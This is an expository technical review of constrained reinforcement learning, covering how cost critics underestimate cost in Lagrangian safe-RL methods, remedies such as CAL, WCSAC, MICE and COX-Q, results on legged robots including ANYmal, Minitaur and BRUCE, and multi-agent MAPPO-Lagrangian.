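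If ten actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 2, the lowest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero. The lowest estimate therefore averages 10 − 1.54 × 2 = 6.9, even though every action has a true cost of 10. The average would be 8.9 with two actions and 5.0 with a hundred.

A Lagrangian actor weighs cost against reward, so it underestimates cost less when λ is small. Suppose the ten actions also have equal true rewards, and the reward estimates have errors of the same size. At λ = 0 the actor chooses on reward alone, and the cost estimate of its chosen action averages the correct 10. The average falls to 7.8 at λ = 1 and 7.1 at λ = 3. The underestimate is largest when λ is high, which usually means the policy has been exceeding its cost limit.

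Real actors take small gradient steps instead of choosing from a list. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, adapt a proof by Fujimoto and colleagues to this case. They conclude that the critic underestimates the cost of the policy it has trained, but they assume that it does not overestimate, on average, the cost of the policy that exact costs would have produced. The proof therefore explains how an underestimate persists better than how it starts.

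### How a small error grows

Because the critic's target includes its own next estimate, small errors on each step add up. A policy that incurs a total cost of 25 over 1,000 steps averages 0.025 per step. With γ = 0.99, its true discounted cost is about 0.025/0.01 = 2.5. If the actor favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and this makes every target 0.01 too low, the critic settles at (0.025 − 0.01)/0.01 = 1.5, which is 40 percent below the true value.

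When the critic underestimates an action's cost, new experience can correct the error, because the agent takes the action and records its real cost. But the agent has to actually violate the constraint for this to happen, and in a replay buffer of a million transitions, the new ones make up only a small part of each batch.

TD3 learns from the lower of two reward critics, and applying the same rule to cost critics makes the underestimation of cost worse. In the ten-action example, taking the lower of two independent estimates for each action reduces the average minimum from 6.9 to 6.3. Taking the higher of the two raises it to 8.7, still below the true value of 10.

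### Errors of level and errors of order

An error in the cost critic can reach the policy through the multiplier λ or through the actor's gradient. Suppose the true cost is 30, the critic's estimate is 20 and the limit is 25, all on the same scale. With a multiplier learning rate of 0.035, λ should rise by 0.175. If the algorithm uses the critic's estimate, λ falls by 0.175. The actor then gives cost less weight, and the true cost rises further. If the critic stays 10 too low, λ stops moving only when the estimate reaches 25 and the true cost is 35.

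If the cost critic's error is the same for every action, it does not harm the actor's gradient. Subtracting 10 from every estimate leaves the differences between actions unchanged, and the actor learns only from those differences. So if the multiplier λ is updated from measured costs rather than the critic's estimates, a uniform error has no effect on training.

Conversely, a critic with the right average moves λ correctly but may still assign a hazard a lower cost than a detour. As in PPO-Lagrangian, raising λ can't correct that ranking.

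Wu and colleagues use this distinction to explain why cost is harder to estimate than reward. A reward critic can be far off and still improve the policy if it ranks actions correctly, because the algorithm never compares total reward with a fixed number. A cost critic used to set λ must also estimate the level of cost accurately, because the algorithm compares that estimate with the limit. This contrast is slightly overstated, since the size of reward differences also matters once the actor weighs reward against cost.

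They add that even a slight error can make λ completely wrong, because the ideal λ for a fixed policy is infinite if its cost is just above the limit and zero if it is just below. A slowly changing multiplier is less sensitive to such errors. If the critic underestimates the cost by a constant 1 and training settles, the true cost will be about 1 above the limit, as in the example where an error of 10 led to a cost of 35.

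### Converting the limit for a discounted critic

Even a perfectly accurate critic misleads λ if the designer compares its discounted prediction with the undiscounted episodic limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, convert an episodic limit d into a limit for the critic with a formula from a 2022 paper on another off-policy method, CVPO:

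d_critic = d(1 − γ^T) / [T(1 − γ)],

where T is the number of decisions in an episode. For d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the result is 2.50, a tenth of the episodic limit.

The converted limit depends heavily on episode length and discount. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* reports 9.19 for tasks in which the robot repeats each action four times and so makes 250 decisions per episode. For Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, with an original limit of 10, 400 decisions per episode and γ = 0.975, the formula gives 1.0.

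The conversion assumes that cost is spread evenly over the episode. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 900 adds only about 0.0001 to an accurate critic's first-step estimate, so a multiplier updated from first-step estimates alone would barely change. Averaging the estimates over states from the whole episode largely avoids this problem.

Converting the critic's estimate to episodic cost also magnifies its errors. With 1,000-step episodes and γ = 0.99, an error of 1 in the estimate becomes an error of 10 in episodic cost. The error of 0.01 per step in the earlier example would therefore make training settle at an episodic cost of 35.

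### Comparing critics with real costs

Wu and colleagues measured the critic's bias by running SAC-Lagrangian's current policy for 100 test episodes at intervals during training and comparing the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both of their example tasks, the critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly. The paper shows the bias only as curves, so its exact size is hard to state.

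Gao and colleagues found the same bias in on-policy methods. They compared the cost critics' estimates in CPO and the PID Lagrangian with averages over 1,000 episodes of the current policy, and the estimates were consistently too low in several environments. This is surprising at first because on-policy critics learn from fresh data. Part of the reason may be that a new network typically predicts values near zero, while the true cost is positive. Gao and colleagues note that in high-cost regions a random starting value is likely to be below the true one. If so, minimization is not the only cause of the bias.

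Sparse costs seem to prolong this early phase. In Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, critics underestimated cost early in training, and the policies exceeded their cost limits in both training and testing. They conclude that underestimation, more than exploration, is the main obstacle when costs are sparse.

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, released in October 2026, reports the most extreme case. Its SAC-Lagrangian baseline had costs of 0 or 1 per step and γ = 0.99, so a correct estimate had to lie between 0 and 100. The cost critic reached about −800, and the return collapsed. When the estimated cost is negative, the term λQ_C rewards the actor, and nothing limits how much the actor can gain by choosing actions with still lower estimates. If the per-step cost is zero, an average error of −8 in each target would bring the critic to −800. The paper gives this result in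 a single remark and doesn't name the task.

Hogewind and colleagues ran into this problem while training robots from camera images. They first updated λ from the critic's average prediction over stored states, but the critic's bias was large enough to prevent safe policies. The techniques that Fujimoto and colleagues had proposed for TD3 did not solve the problem. Hogewind and colleagues attributed the bias to the robots' limited view of their surroundings, off-policy learning and targets that relied on the critic after a single step. When they instead updated λ from the actual undiscounted cost of training episodes, they found the updates stable and effective, provided that the multiplier's learning rate was low enough.

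### Floors and measured costs

The simplest remedy is to floor the critic's cost estimate at zero. This keeps the estimate from falling to −800, but it cannot correct an estimate of 20 when the true cost is 30. If the floor applies to the value that the actor uses, it also gives all actions with negative estimates the same cost, so the actor gets no information about which is safer.

Updating λ from measured episode costs removes the critic's error from that update and makes the discount conversion unnecessary, but the error still affects the actor's gradient. The step size also needs tuning for each task. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* also updates its multiplier from measured costs, and its chosen step sizes ranged from 0.002 on Hopper to 0.12 on Humanoid. Swimmer needed a large value because its episodes never end early, which means fewer updates. Hogewind and colleagues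 give their default learning rate as 0.000002 in the text and 0.0002 in the appendix, which makes a method this sensitive hard to reproduce.

### Upper bounds from several critics

Wu and colleagues' method, CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), raises the estimate instead. It trains four to six cost critics on the same data from different starting weights, and uses

Q_UCB = mean of the critics + k × their standard deviation.

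If four critics predict costs of 18, 20, 22 and 24, the mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 2.24. The upper bound is the mean plus k standard deviations, which is 22.1 with k = 0.5, the value in almost all of Wu and colleagues' experiments, and 25.5 with k = 2. Under a cost limit of 25, λ would fall with k = 0.5 and rise with k = 2. If the true cost is 30, both bounds are too low, because disagreement among critics does not measure an error they all share.

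CAL also replaces λ in the actor's update with

λ̃ = max(0, λ + b(Q_UCB − d)),

where b is a constant, usually 10, and Q_UCB is averaged over a batch. If λ = 1 and the bound is 0.2 above the limit, the actor immediately uses a weight of 3. If the bound is 0.1 below the limit, the weight drops to zero. This damps the swings caused by a slow λ, but it makes the actor depend directly on the level of the cost estimate.

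With k = 0, CAL violated the constraint much more often and ended without a feasible policy on two of the tested tasks. A larger k generally lowered the cost, but too large a value also limited the reward. In the main comparison, CAL outperformed three off-policy rivals when data were limited. It made 20 updates per environment step on most tasks, more than its rivals did by default, but giving the rivals extra updates improved their rewards and not their constraint satisfaction.

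Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. The bidding policy could change only once a week, and the constraint was each advertiser's target return on spending. In the fourth week, CAL brought in 226 units of payment and missed the target in 17.3 percent of cases, compared with 96 units and 19.5 percent for the best of the four competing methods. CAL was clearly ahead, but it was still far from satisfying the constraint reliably.

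Later users have often made CAL less cautious. Li and colleagues reduced the updates to one per step because, with costs of 0 or 1, many updates per step quickly made the policy too conservative. Wu and colleagues had instead used the speed itself as the cost on speed-limit tasks, which gives the critic information at every step. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* lists k = 0 for its CAL baseline on nine of ten tasks, although it describes the baseline as starting from the published settings. On those nine tasks the baseline uses the average of the critics instead of an upper bound, so its scores provide little evidence about CAL's main remedy.

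### Critics for the worst episodes

WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic, 2021) constrains the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the cost, which is the average of the worst outcomes. If nine episodes cost 10 and one costs 100, the mean is 19, which meets a limit of 25. The CVaR for the worst tenth is 100, so the policy would violate the same limit on CVaR. WCSAC estimates CVaR by learning the cost's mean and variance. Wu and colleagues found that this learned variance was less stable than the spread of several critics' estimates.

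A tail estimate of cost offsets underestimation because it is normally higher than the mean. But it also makes the constraint stricter, since a policy can meet the original limit on average and still exceed it in its worst episodes. The designer may therefore give up more reward than intended.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) trains the policy on the critic's tail estimate but updates λ from the measured tail of recent episode costs, so that λ would reflect real safety performance regardless of errors in the critic. The critic predicts the whole distribution of future cost. If its root-mean-square error across that distribution is δ, the error in the average of the worst fraction ε is at most δ/√ε. This bound is 3.2δ for the worst tenth and grows looser for rarer events.

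The method had the lowest cost on seven of ten tasks. The results below compare it with two rival methods on two speed-limit tasks, using five seeds and a limit of 25.

| Method | Ant: return, cost | HalfCheetah: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1707, 13.7 | 2777, 7.2 |
| WCSAC | 2846, 10.6 | 2814, 0.0 |
| Safe Langevin SAC | 3104, 3.6 | 2828, 0.0 |

Tail-risk critics did not reduce the return on these tasks. The comparison can't show how much using measured tail costs improved λ, because Safe Langevin SAC also trains a group of reward critics with added noise to keep them diverse. On HalfCheetah, WCSAC did almost as well without these changes.

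### Extra cost near remembered hazards

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), raises cost estimates only near states where the agent has already incurred cost. It stores those states in compressed form and compares each new state with its ten nearest neighbors in the memory. The similarity to a neighbor at distance l is 0.001/(l² + 0.001), which is 1 for an identical state and 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. MICE sums the similarities, takes the square root as the extra cost, then normalizes it and multiplies it by a weight β.

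The weight β rises when the critic's estimate is below the cost measured along recent trajectories, and falls when it is above. A factor of γ^n also shrinks β as the number of updates n grows, so that the critic can converge to the true cost. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.007 after 500. The protection is therefore strongest early in training, when Li and colleagues saw the worst underestimation in their navigation tasks.

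In the experiments, MICE's estimates started closer to the true cost than those of the other methods and gradually converged to it. When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with fixed amounts of 3, 5 and 15, returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This fits the distinction between level and order, since a constant raises the predicted cost everywhere but doesn't help the actor tell a dangerous state from a safe one.

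MICE has to search its memory each time it encounters a new state. Comparing each state with more neighbors made policies safer but required more computation. MICE also needs real unsafe experiences to fill the memory, though Gao and colleagues suggest using existing datasets where such experiences would be too expensive.

### Limiting exploration by predicted cost

Off-policy agents can try actions that differ from their current policy, and so incur extra cost while collecting data. Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, shifts each action to raise an optimistic estimate of reward, but limits the shift by predicted cost. If the predicted cost is 2.0, the limit is 2.5 and the full shift would add 1.0, the agent applies half the shift. If the predicted cost already exceeds the limit, COX-Q looks for a direction that lowers predicted cost without lowering predicted reward. It also reduces the maximum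 shift when recent measured costs are too high.

COX-Q's cost critics predict many points of the cost distribution. On speed-limit tasks, COX-Q pools the predictions of five critics, discards the lowest few, and trains on the rest. Discarding predictions slowed learning on the navigation tasks, where both costs and rewards are rare, so COX-Q kept all of them on those tasks and used a tail estimate for both the actor and λ. The critics' bias on the navigation tasks converged to about zero.

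The exploration rule itself relies on the cost critic, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so if the critic underestimates cost, the rule allows too large a shift. On the navigation tasks, versions with and without the rule performed similarly. On speed-limit tasks, the rule reduced the cost incurred during data collection, but the result is hard to judge because the paper gives the limit for those tasks as 5 in the text and 25 in the appendix.

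Li and colleagues also tested COX-Q in simulated traffic, with one training run per method and 2,000 test episodes. At an intersection, its policy had 12 collisions, compared with 23 for CAL and 33 for SAC-Lagrangian. During training at the intersection, however, COX-Q had 1,123 collisions and off-road events, compared with 739 for CAL. CAL also had fewer of these events in the other two traffic scenarios. A version with optimistic exploration but without COX-Q's cost limits had 3,589 at the intersection, so the limits helped, but exploration still made training less safe.

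### Separating the multiplier from the policy

Most of these experiments change the cost signal for the policy and for λ together, so they can't show which change helped.

| Method | Cost signal for the policy | Cost signal for λ |
|---|---|---|
| Hogewind and colleagues, first version | Critic | Critic |
| Hogewind and colleagues, final version | Critic | Measured episode cost |
| SAC-Lagrangian in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* | Critic, later with a floor | Measured episode cost |
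| CAL | Upper bound from several critics | Same upper bound |
| Safe Langevin SAC | Critic's tail estimate | Measured tail of recent episodes |
| MICE with a PID multiplier | Critic with extra cost | Measured cost plus a term from the critic |
| COX-Q | Distribution critics | Same critics |

The collapse at −800 is the clearest evidence that critic errors can do harm through the policy alone, because λ followed measured costs in that run. The PID Lagrangian in Gao and colleagues' study also uses measured costs for λ, so its critic's bias could affect only the policy. But their corrected version changes the signals to both the policy and λ, so its improvement isn't proof that the policy's gradient caused the violations.

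The best evidence of harm through the multiplier comes from Hogewind and colleagues, who stopped using the critic to update λ but kept using it to train the policy. However, their switch from predicted to measured costs also replaced stored states with fresh episodes and discounted cost with undiscounted cost. They don't report whether the first version converted the limit of 25 to a discounted limit, which would have been about 9.2 with their cost discount of 0.995 and 500 decisions per episode. An unconverted limit could have kept the algorithm from learning safe policies even with an accurate critic. They also describe the failure only in words, without learning curves for the abandoned version.

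OmniSafe's SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on nine of ten tasks, which suggests that a plain cost critic is often good enough for the actor when λ follows measured costs. A direct test would train four versions of SAC-Lagrangian, pairing either a plain or a corrected critic for the policy with either a converted critic estimate or measured costs for λ. If the plain critic failed only when it also set λ, its errors would be doing harm mainly through the multiplier.

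## Legged robots and other hardware

Researchers had used learned multipliers on physical robots by 2019. A few have trained on the robot itself, where each fall can damage it. Most train in simulation and copy the finished policy to the robot. The multiplier is then adjusted using only simulated costs, so the policy may exceed the cost limit on the hardware.

### An arm that had to keep a cube in view

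In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained a real Sawyer arm to carry a cube to random target positions in front of a camera. Obstacles blocked part of the camera's view, and the constraint required the cube to be visible in at least 95 percent of time steps. The base algorithm was MPO, an off-policy actor-critic method that samples several actions for each stored state and fits the policy to those the critic rates highest.

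The multiplier λ weights the constrained quantity, as in the other algorithms, but here the critic network outputs a separate λ for each state, so visibility can count heavily behind an obstacle and lightly in the open. Each λ rises where the critic predicts too little visibility and falls where it predicts more than enough. Training started with nearly all the weight on visibility. The arm satisfied that constraint after about 200 training steps, by the critic's estimate, and the weight on reaching the target then grew to about 80 percent.

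The paper does not report how many hours the robot ran. Its learning curves plot the critic's predicted visibility, not a count of the frames in which the camera lost the cube. The evidence that the real arm met its 95 percent limit therefore comes from the same critic that was used to set λ.

Bohez and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot, the Minitaur, but only in simulation. It had to walk at least 0.5 meters per second while using as little power as possible. With one λ for all states, the robot swung between walking too slowly and too fast. With a λ for each state, it averaged 0.05 meters per second above the minimum, at a power penalty of 143 watts. With the best fixed weight on power, it averaged 0.13 meters per second above the minimum, at 251 watts.

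In a later arm study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm*, Kovač and Farkaš (2023) tested PPO-Lagrangian only in simulation. The average collision cost fell from 17.6 to 11.9 when the policy controlled the arm's tip and from 23.8 to 17.0 when it controlled the joints directly, but learning took longer.

### Learning to walk on a real Minitaur

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained a real 7-kilogram Minitaur from scratch with a constraint inside SAC. They limited the tilt of its body, allowing 15 degrees of pitch and 30 degrees of roll. The safety margin at each step is

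min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|),

and the constraint requires the expected margin to be at least zero. A second critic predicts future margins, and the actor maximizes predicted reward plus λ times predicted margin.

λ changes at every control step. It rises if the average margin over a batch of stored states is negative, and falls if it is positive. This formula uses the tilt that the robot actually recorded. The SafeRL-Kit library, which credits the update to this paper, puts a critic's prediction there instead and so adds a source of error that the original did not have.

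Ha and colleagues write the constraint as if it applied at every time step, but a single λ can only enforce an average. If the robot spends nine steps at 5 degrees of pitch (a margin of 10) and one step at 90 degrees (a margin of −75), the average margin is 1.5, so the average constraint is satisfied even though the robot has fallen over.

On flat ground, the robot learned to walk forward and backward in 1.5 hours, using about 60,000 time steps for each direction. At 50 steps per second, that is 40 minutes of movement for both directions together. Some of the remaining time went to standing up after falls, which took more than 12 seconds each time. Learning took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on a doormat with crevices.

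The paper counts manual resets on the real robot, but not falls. Two of the three runs on flat ground needed no resets and the third needed two, while runs on the mattress and doormat needed 20 to 30. An earlier SAC system had needed hundreds. Most of this improvement probably has little to do with the multiplier, because the robot got up by itself with a hand-designed controller, and a scheduler kept it inside the training area by choosing the walking direction that led back to the middle.

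The fall counts come from simulation, with five seeds. The robot fell about 40 times while learning with the tilt constraint and over 100 times without it. A well-chosen fixed penalty led to fewer falls than the learned multiplier. Finding that penalty took several training runs, which is easy in simulation but hard to justify on a physical robot that falls dozens of times per run.

### Five algorithms on a simulated ANYmal

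Falls in simulation don't damage the robot, and by 2020 researchers were combining simulated training with constraints for larger robots. *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) used a constrained form of PPO for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing 33 kilograms.

The most direct comparison of algorithms for this purpose is by Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*. A simulated ANYmal had to follow velocity commands on flat ground without moving any joint faster than 6 radians per second. They tested PPO-Lagrangian and four rivals:

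- P3O subtracts a fixed weight, κ, times the predicted cost above the limit, and nothing below it.
- IPO adds a logarithmic penalty that grows steeply as cost approaches the limit.
- CRPO improves reward while the limit holds and reduces cost while it does not.
- FOCOPS first solves for an ideal constrained policy, then fits the network to it.

N-P3O and N-IPO are versions that rescale the cost advantages to a standard size. PPO-Lagrangian, CRPO and FOCOPS had the same rescaling.

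| Algorithm | Reward | Violations per episode | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 24.96 | 533.44 | – |
| N-P3O | 24.13 | 0.49 | 1 |
| P3O | 24.13 | 0.96 | 5 |
| CRPO | 22.28 | 0.96 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.68 | 0.99 | 5 |
| N-IPO | 24.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| FOCOPS | 22.65 | 15.82 | 5 |

PPO-Lagrangian ranked fourth of six on both violations and reward. The gaps near the top are small relative to the standard deviations of the violation counts, which are about 1. Lee and colleagues chose N-P3O mainly because it worked with the first setting they tried.

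The limit in this test was zero, so λ could only rise, as in the zero-cost benchmark described earlier, and the result depended on where it started. The tuning table lists starting values such as −1.3, which make sense only because the code keeps λ positive by passing the number through a softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ). If the code treats the starting value the same way, the first attempt, which earned a reward of only 1.69, began at λ = 0.69. Fixing λ at about 0.47 also failed, but fixing it at 0.20 gave a reward of 25.05 with 4.42 violations.

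The best run started λ at 0.24 and let it rise. With a learning rate of 0.001 and roughly 800 iterations, λ could have reached about 0.47, the value that had prevented learning when used from the start. The robot apparently had to learn to walk before the penalty became large. Lee and colleagues noticed the same thing with N-P3O, and their training details describe a multiplier κ that starts at 0.1 and slowly doubles on a schedule, rather than in response to the measured cost.

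They also found that when the policy almost never violated its constraint, an ordinary cost critic often predicted negative costs. Forcing its output to be positive reduced violations from 0.28 to 0.05 per episode on a torque-limited task, with almost the same reward.

The hardware test used a version of the robot with wheels on its legs and compared N-P3O only with PPO trained on penalties, leaving out PPO-Lagrangian. The training limits were 6 radians per second and 75 newton-meters of torque, well below the motors' real limits of about 8 and 100, so a brief violation was unlikely to damage anything.

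When the robot crossed a 20-centimeter block, the N-P3O policy slowed down before stepping off, while the PPO policy sped up. N-P3O exceeded the speed limit in two short peaks and stayed within the torque limit. PPO broke the limits much more often. The paper plots these results from single crossings and gives no violation rates for them. A version published the next year, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), extended the comparison to three robot models.

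### A torque limit and the weight it replaces

The PPO baseline in that test shows what a constraint replaces. At each time step, it subtracts

0.01 × (torque above the limit)²

for every joint. With a limit of 75 newton-meters, a joint at 77 loses 0.04 points, a joint at 85 loses 1 and a joint at 100 loses 6.25. Following the commanded velocity perfectly earns 1 point. A small excess is therefore almost free, and the weight of 0.01 gives no hint of how often the robot will exceed 75. Nor does the weight suit other robots. On a light robot with a limit of 3 newton-meters, a joint at twice its limit would lose only 0.09. Torque was also just one of seven physical penalties, each with its own weight.

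Lee and colleagues turn the torque limit into a constraint by assigning a cost of 1 to every step in which any joint exceeds 75 newton-meters and setting the cost limit to zero. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) uses the fraction of joints over their torque limits as the cost and allows an average of 0.025. One joint out of 12 contributes 0.083, so an average of 0.025 allows a single joint to exceed its maximum in 30 percent of time steps. This is much looser than the number suggests, but the designer can calculate it before training.

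In PPO-Lagrangian, the learned λ would replace the hand-chosen 0.01. RCPO similarly limited the average torque of its simulated robots, but a cost that counts time above a maximum is more relevant to an engineer evaluating a motor.

Counting time also has a drawback, because it treats 76 newton-meters the same as 100. Lee and colleagues used N-P3O to compare a yes-or-no cost with a squared cost for joint speed. The yes-or-no cost led to 0.53 violations per episode, and the squared cost led to 2.77, though these were smaller.

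### Why roboticists chose barriers and terminations

Kim and colleagues rejected Lagrangian methods because they are sensitive to settings such as the starting multiplier and often train unstably. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) give the same reason and object more broadly to constrained methods that need extra critics and extra terms in the policy's loss. Both papers cite the 2017 CPO paper as evidence of instability, but Safety Gym had reversed that paper's ranking of CPO above Lagrangian methods four years before. Neither paper ran a Lagrangian baseline. However, the failed settings on ANYmal show that the complaint about starting values is fair.

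Kim and colleagues build on IPO. For each constraint, they add log(d − J_C)/t to the objective, where t is usually 100. The resulting weight on cost, before they rescale the advantages, is 1/[t(d − J_C)]. With t = 100, it is 0.01 when the cost is 1 below the limit and 1 when the cost is 0.01 below. The weight depends only on the current cost, so unlike λ, it cannot stay high after the cost has come down. The logarithm is undefined above the limit, where an untrained policy usually starts, so they loosen each limit to just above the current cost and tighten it as the policy improves.

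They used this method to train six four-legged robots and one humanoid in simulation, each with 11 constraints and only three reward terms. They ruled out CPO because its computing time grew with the number of constraints. P3O was fast enough, but its policies settled at the constraint limits and sometimes exceeded them.

They also recorded what an engineer has to do to stop a simulated robot from bumping its body, slipping and using the wrong gait. This took nine training runs with penalty weights and three with constraints, one for each problem. One penalty weight on slipping was so high that the score for forward speed fell from 0.96 to 0.78. The result favors constraints in general, so PPO-Lagrangian might have done equally well. They also changed the penalty weights in jumps of ten or a hundred, which made a bad guess more likely.

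CaT, short for "constraints as terminations", has neither a multiplier nor a cost critic. A violation instead reduces all the reward the robot can earn from that moment on, by a fraction

δ = p × (size of the violation) / (largest recent violation).

For most constraints, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. If a joint exceeds its torque limit by 0.5 newton-meters, the largest recent excess is 2 newton-meters, and p is 0.25, then δ is 0.0625. Ten such steps in a row remove almost half of the remaining reward. If a robot violates several constraints at once, only the largest δ counts, which lets CaT handle more than 60 constraint terms without grouping them. However, the designer cannot set an allowed violation rate directly and can only influence it through p.

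In simulation on flat ground, Chane-Sane and colleagues found that CaT exceeded a 3 newton-meter torque limit 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for their reproduction of N-P3O, and earned more reward. This is hard to reconcile with N-P3O's good result on ANYmal, although this test had dozens of constraints instead of one.

Policies from four training runs each made ten attempts at four separate obstacles on a real robot, the 12-joint Solo-12. The robot got past the obstacle in 79.4 percent of these 160 attempts and exceeded its torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. It succeeded only 42.5 percent of the time at climbing stairs sideways, often because it would not climb them, and a robot that doesn't try an obstacle is unlikely to exceed its torque limit. A version that treated the speed command as another constraint succeeded in 90.6 percent of all attempts but exceeded the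 torque limit 1.7 percent of the time.

### A humanoid with an energy budget

PPO-Lagrangian did reach a real humanoid in 2026. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained BRUCE, a robot 70 centimeters tall, to walk at 0.1 meters per second on at most 60 joules of motor energy per 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts. A second constraint kept its left and right steps similar. Both multipliers started at zero and changed through Adam at a rate of 0.001. (The printed update has the wrong sign and would lower λ after a violation, but the plotted multipliers rise as they should.)

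For energy, they summed the recorded costs instead of training a cost critic, which avoids the critic errors described earlier. Their formula discounts energy by 0.90 per step, at 100 steps per second, so energy used more than a few tenths of a second ahead hardly counts. With this discounting, a steady 2.5 watts would come to only 25. The 60-joule limit therefore makes sense only if λ is updated from the undiscounted total.

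In simulation, with ten seeds, PPO-Lagrangian met both limits and settled faster than P3O, which reached a similar energy level. CRPO was unstable. IPO missed the energy limit with a low penalty setting and shortened the episodes with a high one. Raising the multiplier's learning rate tenfold or a hundredfold still brought the energy to about 60 joules. This is the best evidence from robotics against the claim that the method is sensitive to such settings, although it covers only one task and one starting value.

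The result differs from the ANYmal ranking partly because the limit is above zero, so λ can fall as well as rise. Huang and colleagues had to search for the limit, though they did not have to guess a penalty weight. They tried five limits from 20 to 100 joules, which took about four hours each, and picked 60 because the robot still walked stably. For comparison, they tried nine energy weights in PPO, and none gave both low energy use and stable walking.

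PPO-Lagrangian performed less well when the researchers added limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance. Episodes became shorter, and no algorithm met the self-collision limit. They suggest that a humanoid has fewer safe ways to move than a four-legged robot, and that costs of very different sizes are hard for a shared critic to learn. The second explanation seems more likely to matter, since Kim and colleagues had trained a simulated humanoid with 11 constraints.

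*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applies constrained reinforcement learning to Bolt, a two-legged robot. *LoComposition* (2026) uses constraints for a four-legged robot's hardware limits and minimizes energy, the reverse of the choice made for BRUCE. This division seems more natural when no particular energy budget is required. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) points out that energy penalties and energy constraints both work through the objective, where energy is still traded off against speed and stability.

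### Limits checked on the robot

Three of these studies measured a constrained quantity on the hardware and published a number. The simulation column gives the corresponding value before transfer.

| Quantity | Limit | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: fraction of joints outside their angle range | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Same study: fraction above the speed limit | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
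| Same study: fraction above the torque limit | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues: time with any joint above 3 newton-meters | No rate set | 0.5% (flat ground) | 0.5% (obstacles) |
| Huang and colleagues: motor power | 2.5 W | 2.20 W | 1.75 W |

Every measured quantity with a set limit stayed well below it on the robot, so these tests were not a very demanding check of transfer from simulation. The figures from Kim and colleagues come from about 25 minutes of outdoor walking by one robot and cover only the three of 11 constraints that its sensors could observe directly. Foot slip and ground clearance are hard to measure on a robot, so those limits have been verified only in simulation.

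Huang and colleagues averaged the power figure over ten 10-second runs, selected so that the methods being compared walked at similar speeds. On the same robot, PPO used 3.91 watts, and a conventional controller that plans its steps from a physical model used 9.12. At higher speeds, policies trained with limits of 2.9 and 3.3 watts exceeded them even in another simulator, Gazebo, where they used 2.97 and 3.51 watts.

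None of these studies ran both a learned-multiplier method and another constrained method on the same physical robot. The preferences for N-P3O on ANYmal and for PPO-Lagrangian on BRUCE rest on simulated training runs. A fair hardware test would give each method the same nonzero limit and the same number of tuning runs, then count violations over the same course.

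## Teams of agents, since 2021

When several agents learn together, each one's costs depend on what the others do. Suppose two robots share a narrow doorway, and each independently drives in without waiting on 10 percent of approaches, so they collide on 1 percent. The limit is 2.5 percent. Each robot calculates that driving in without waiting twice as often would raise collisions to 2 percent, which is allowed. If both make the change at once, the rate rises to 4 percent, which exceeds the limit.

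*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) proposed two algorithms for constrained multi-agent problems, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO. The agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits, so a team of ten agents with three costs each needs 30 multipliers. In this formulation, an agent's cost at each step depends only on the state and its own action. Its teammates affect its later costs by changing the state. For example, when a car runs a red light, the resulting traffic can endanger other cars.

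### One iteration of MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO is a version of PPO for teams. Its critic sees the whole state during training, while each actor sees only its own observations. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds costs, and one iteration runs as follows:

1. All agents act together under their current policies, for 16,000 steps in the robot experiments.
2. A reward critic shared by the team supplies an advantage A for each joint action. A separate cost critic for each agent and cost supplies the cost advantages.
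3. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
4. The first agent updates its actor with PPO's clipped objective, using A minus each multiplier times the matching cost advantage. It makes five passes over the data and adjusts its multipliers after each.
5. The algorithm multiplies A by ρ, the new probability of the first agent's recorded action divided by the old one. The second agent trains on ρA, the third on ρA times the second agent's ratio, and so on.
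6. After the last agent's turn, the algorithm refits the critics.

The correction factor ρ adjusts the old data for the new behavior of agents that have already updated. If a joint action had an advantage of 3, and the first agent has lowered the probability of its part in that action from 50 percent to 40, the second agent trains on an advantage of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The factor becomes noisier as the team grows. With six agents, the last one's factor is a product of five ratios, so it can range from 0.33 to 2.49 if each ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. Updating in random order at least keeps the same agent from always going last.

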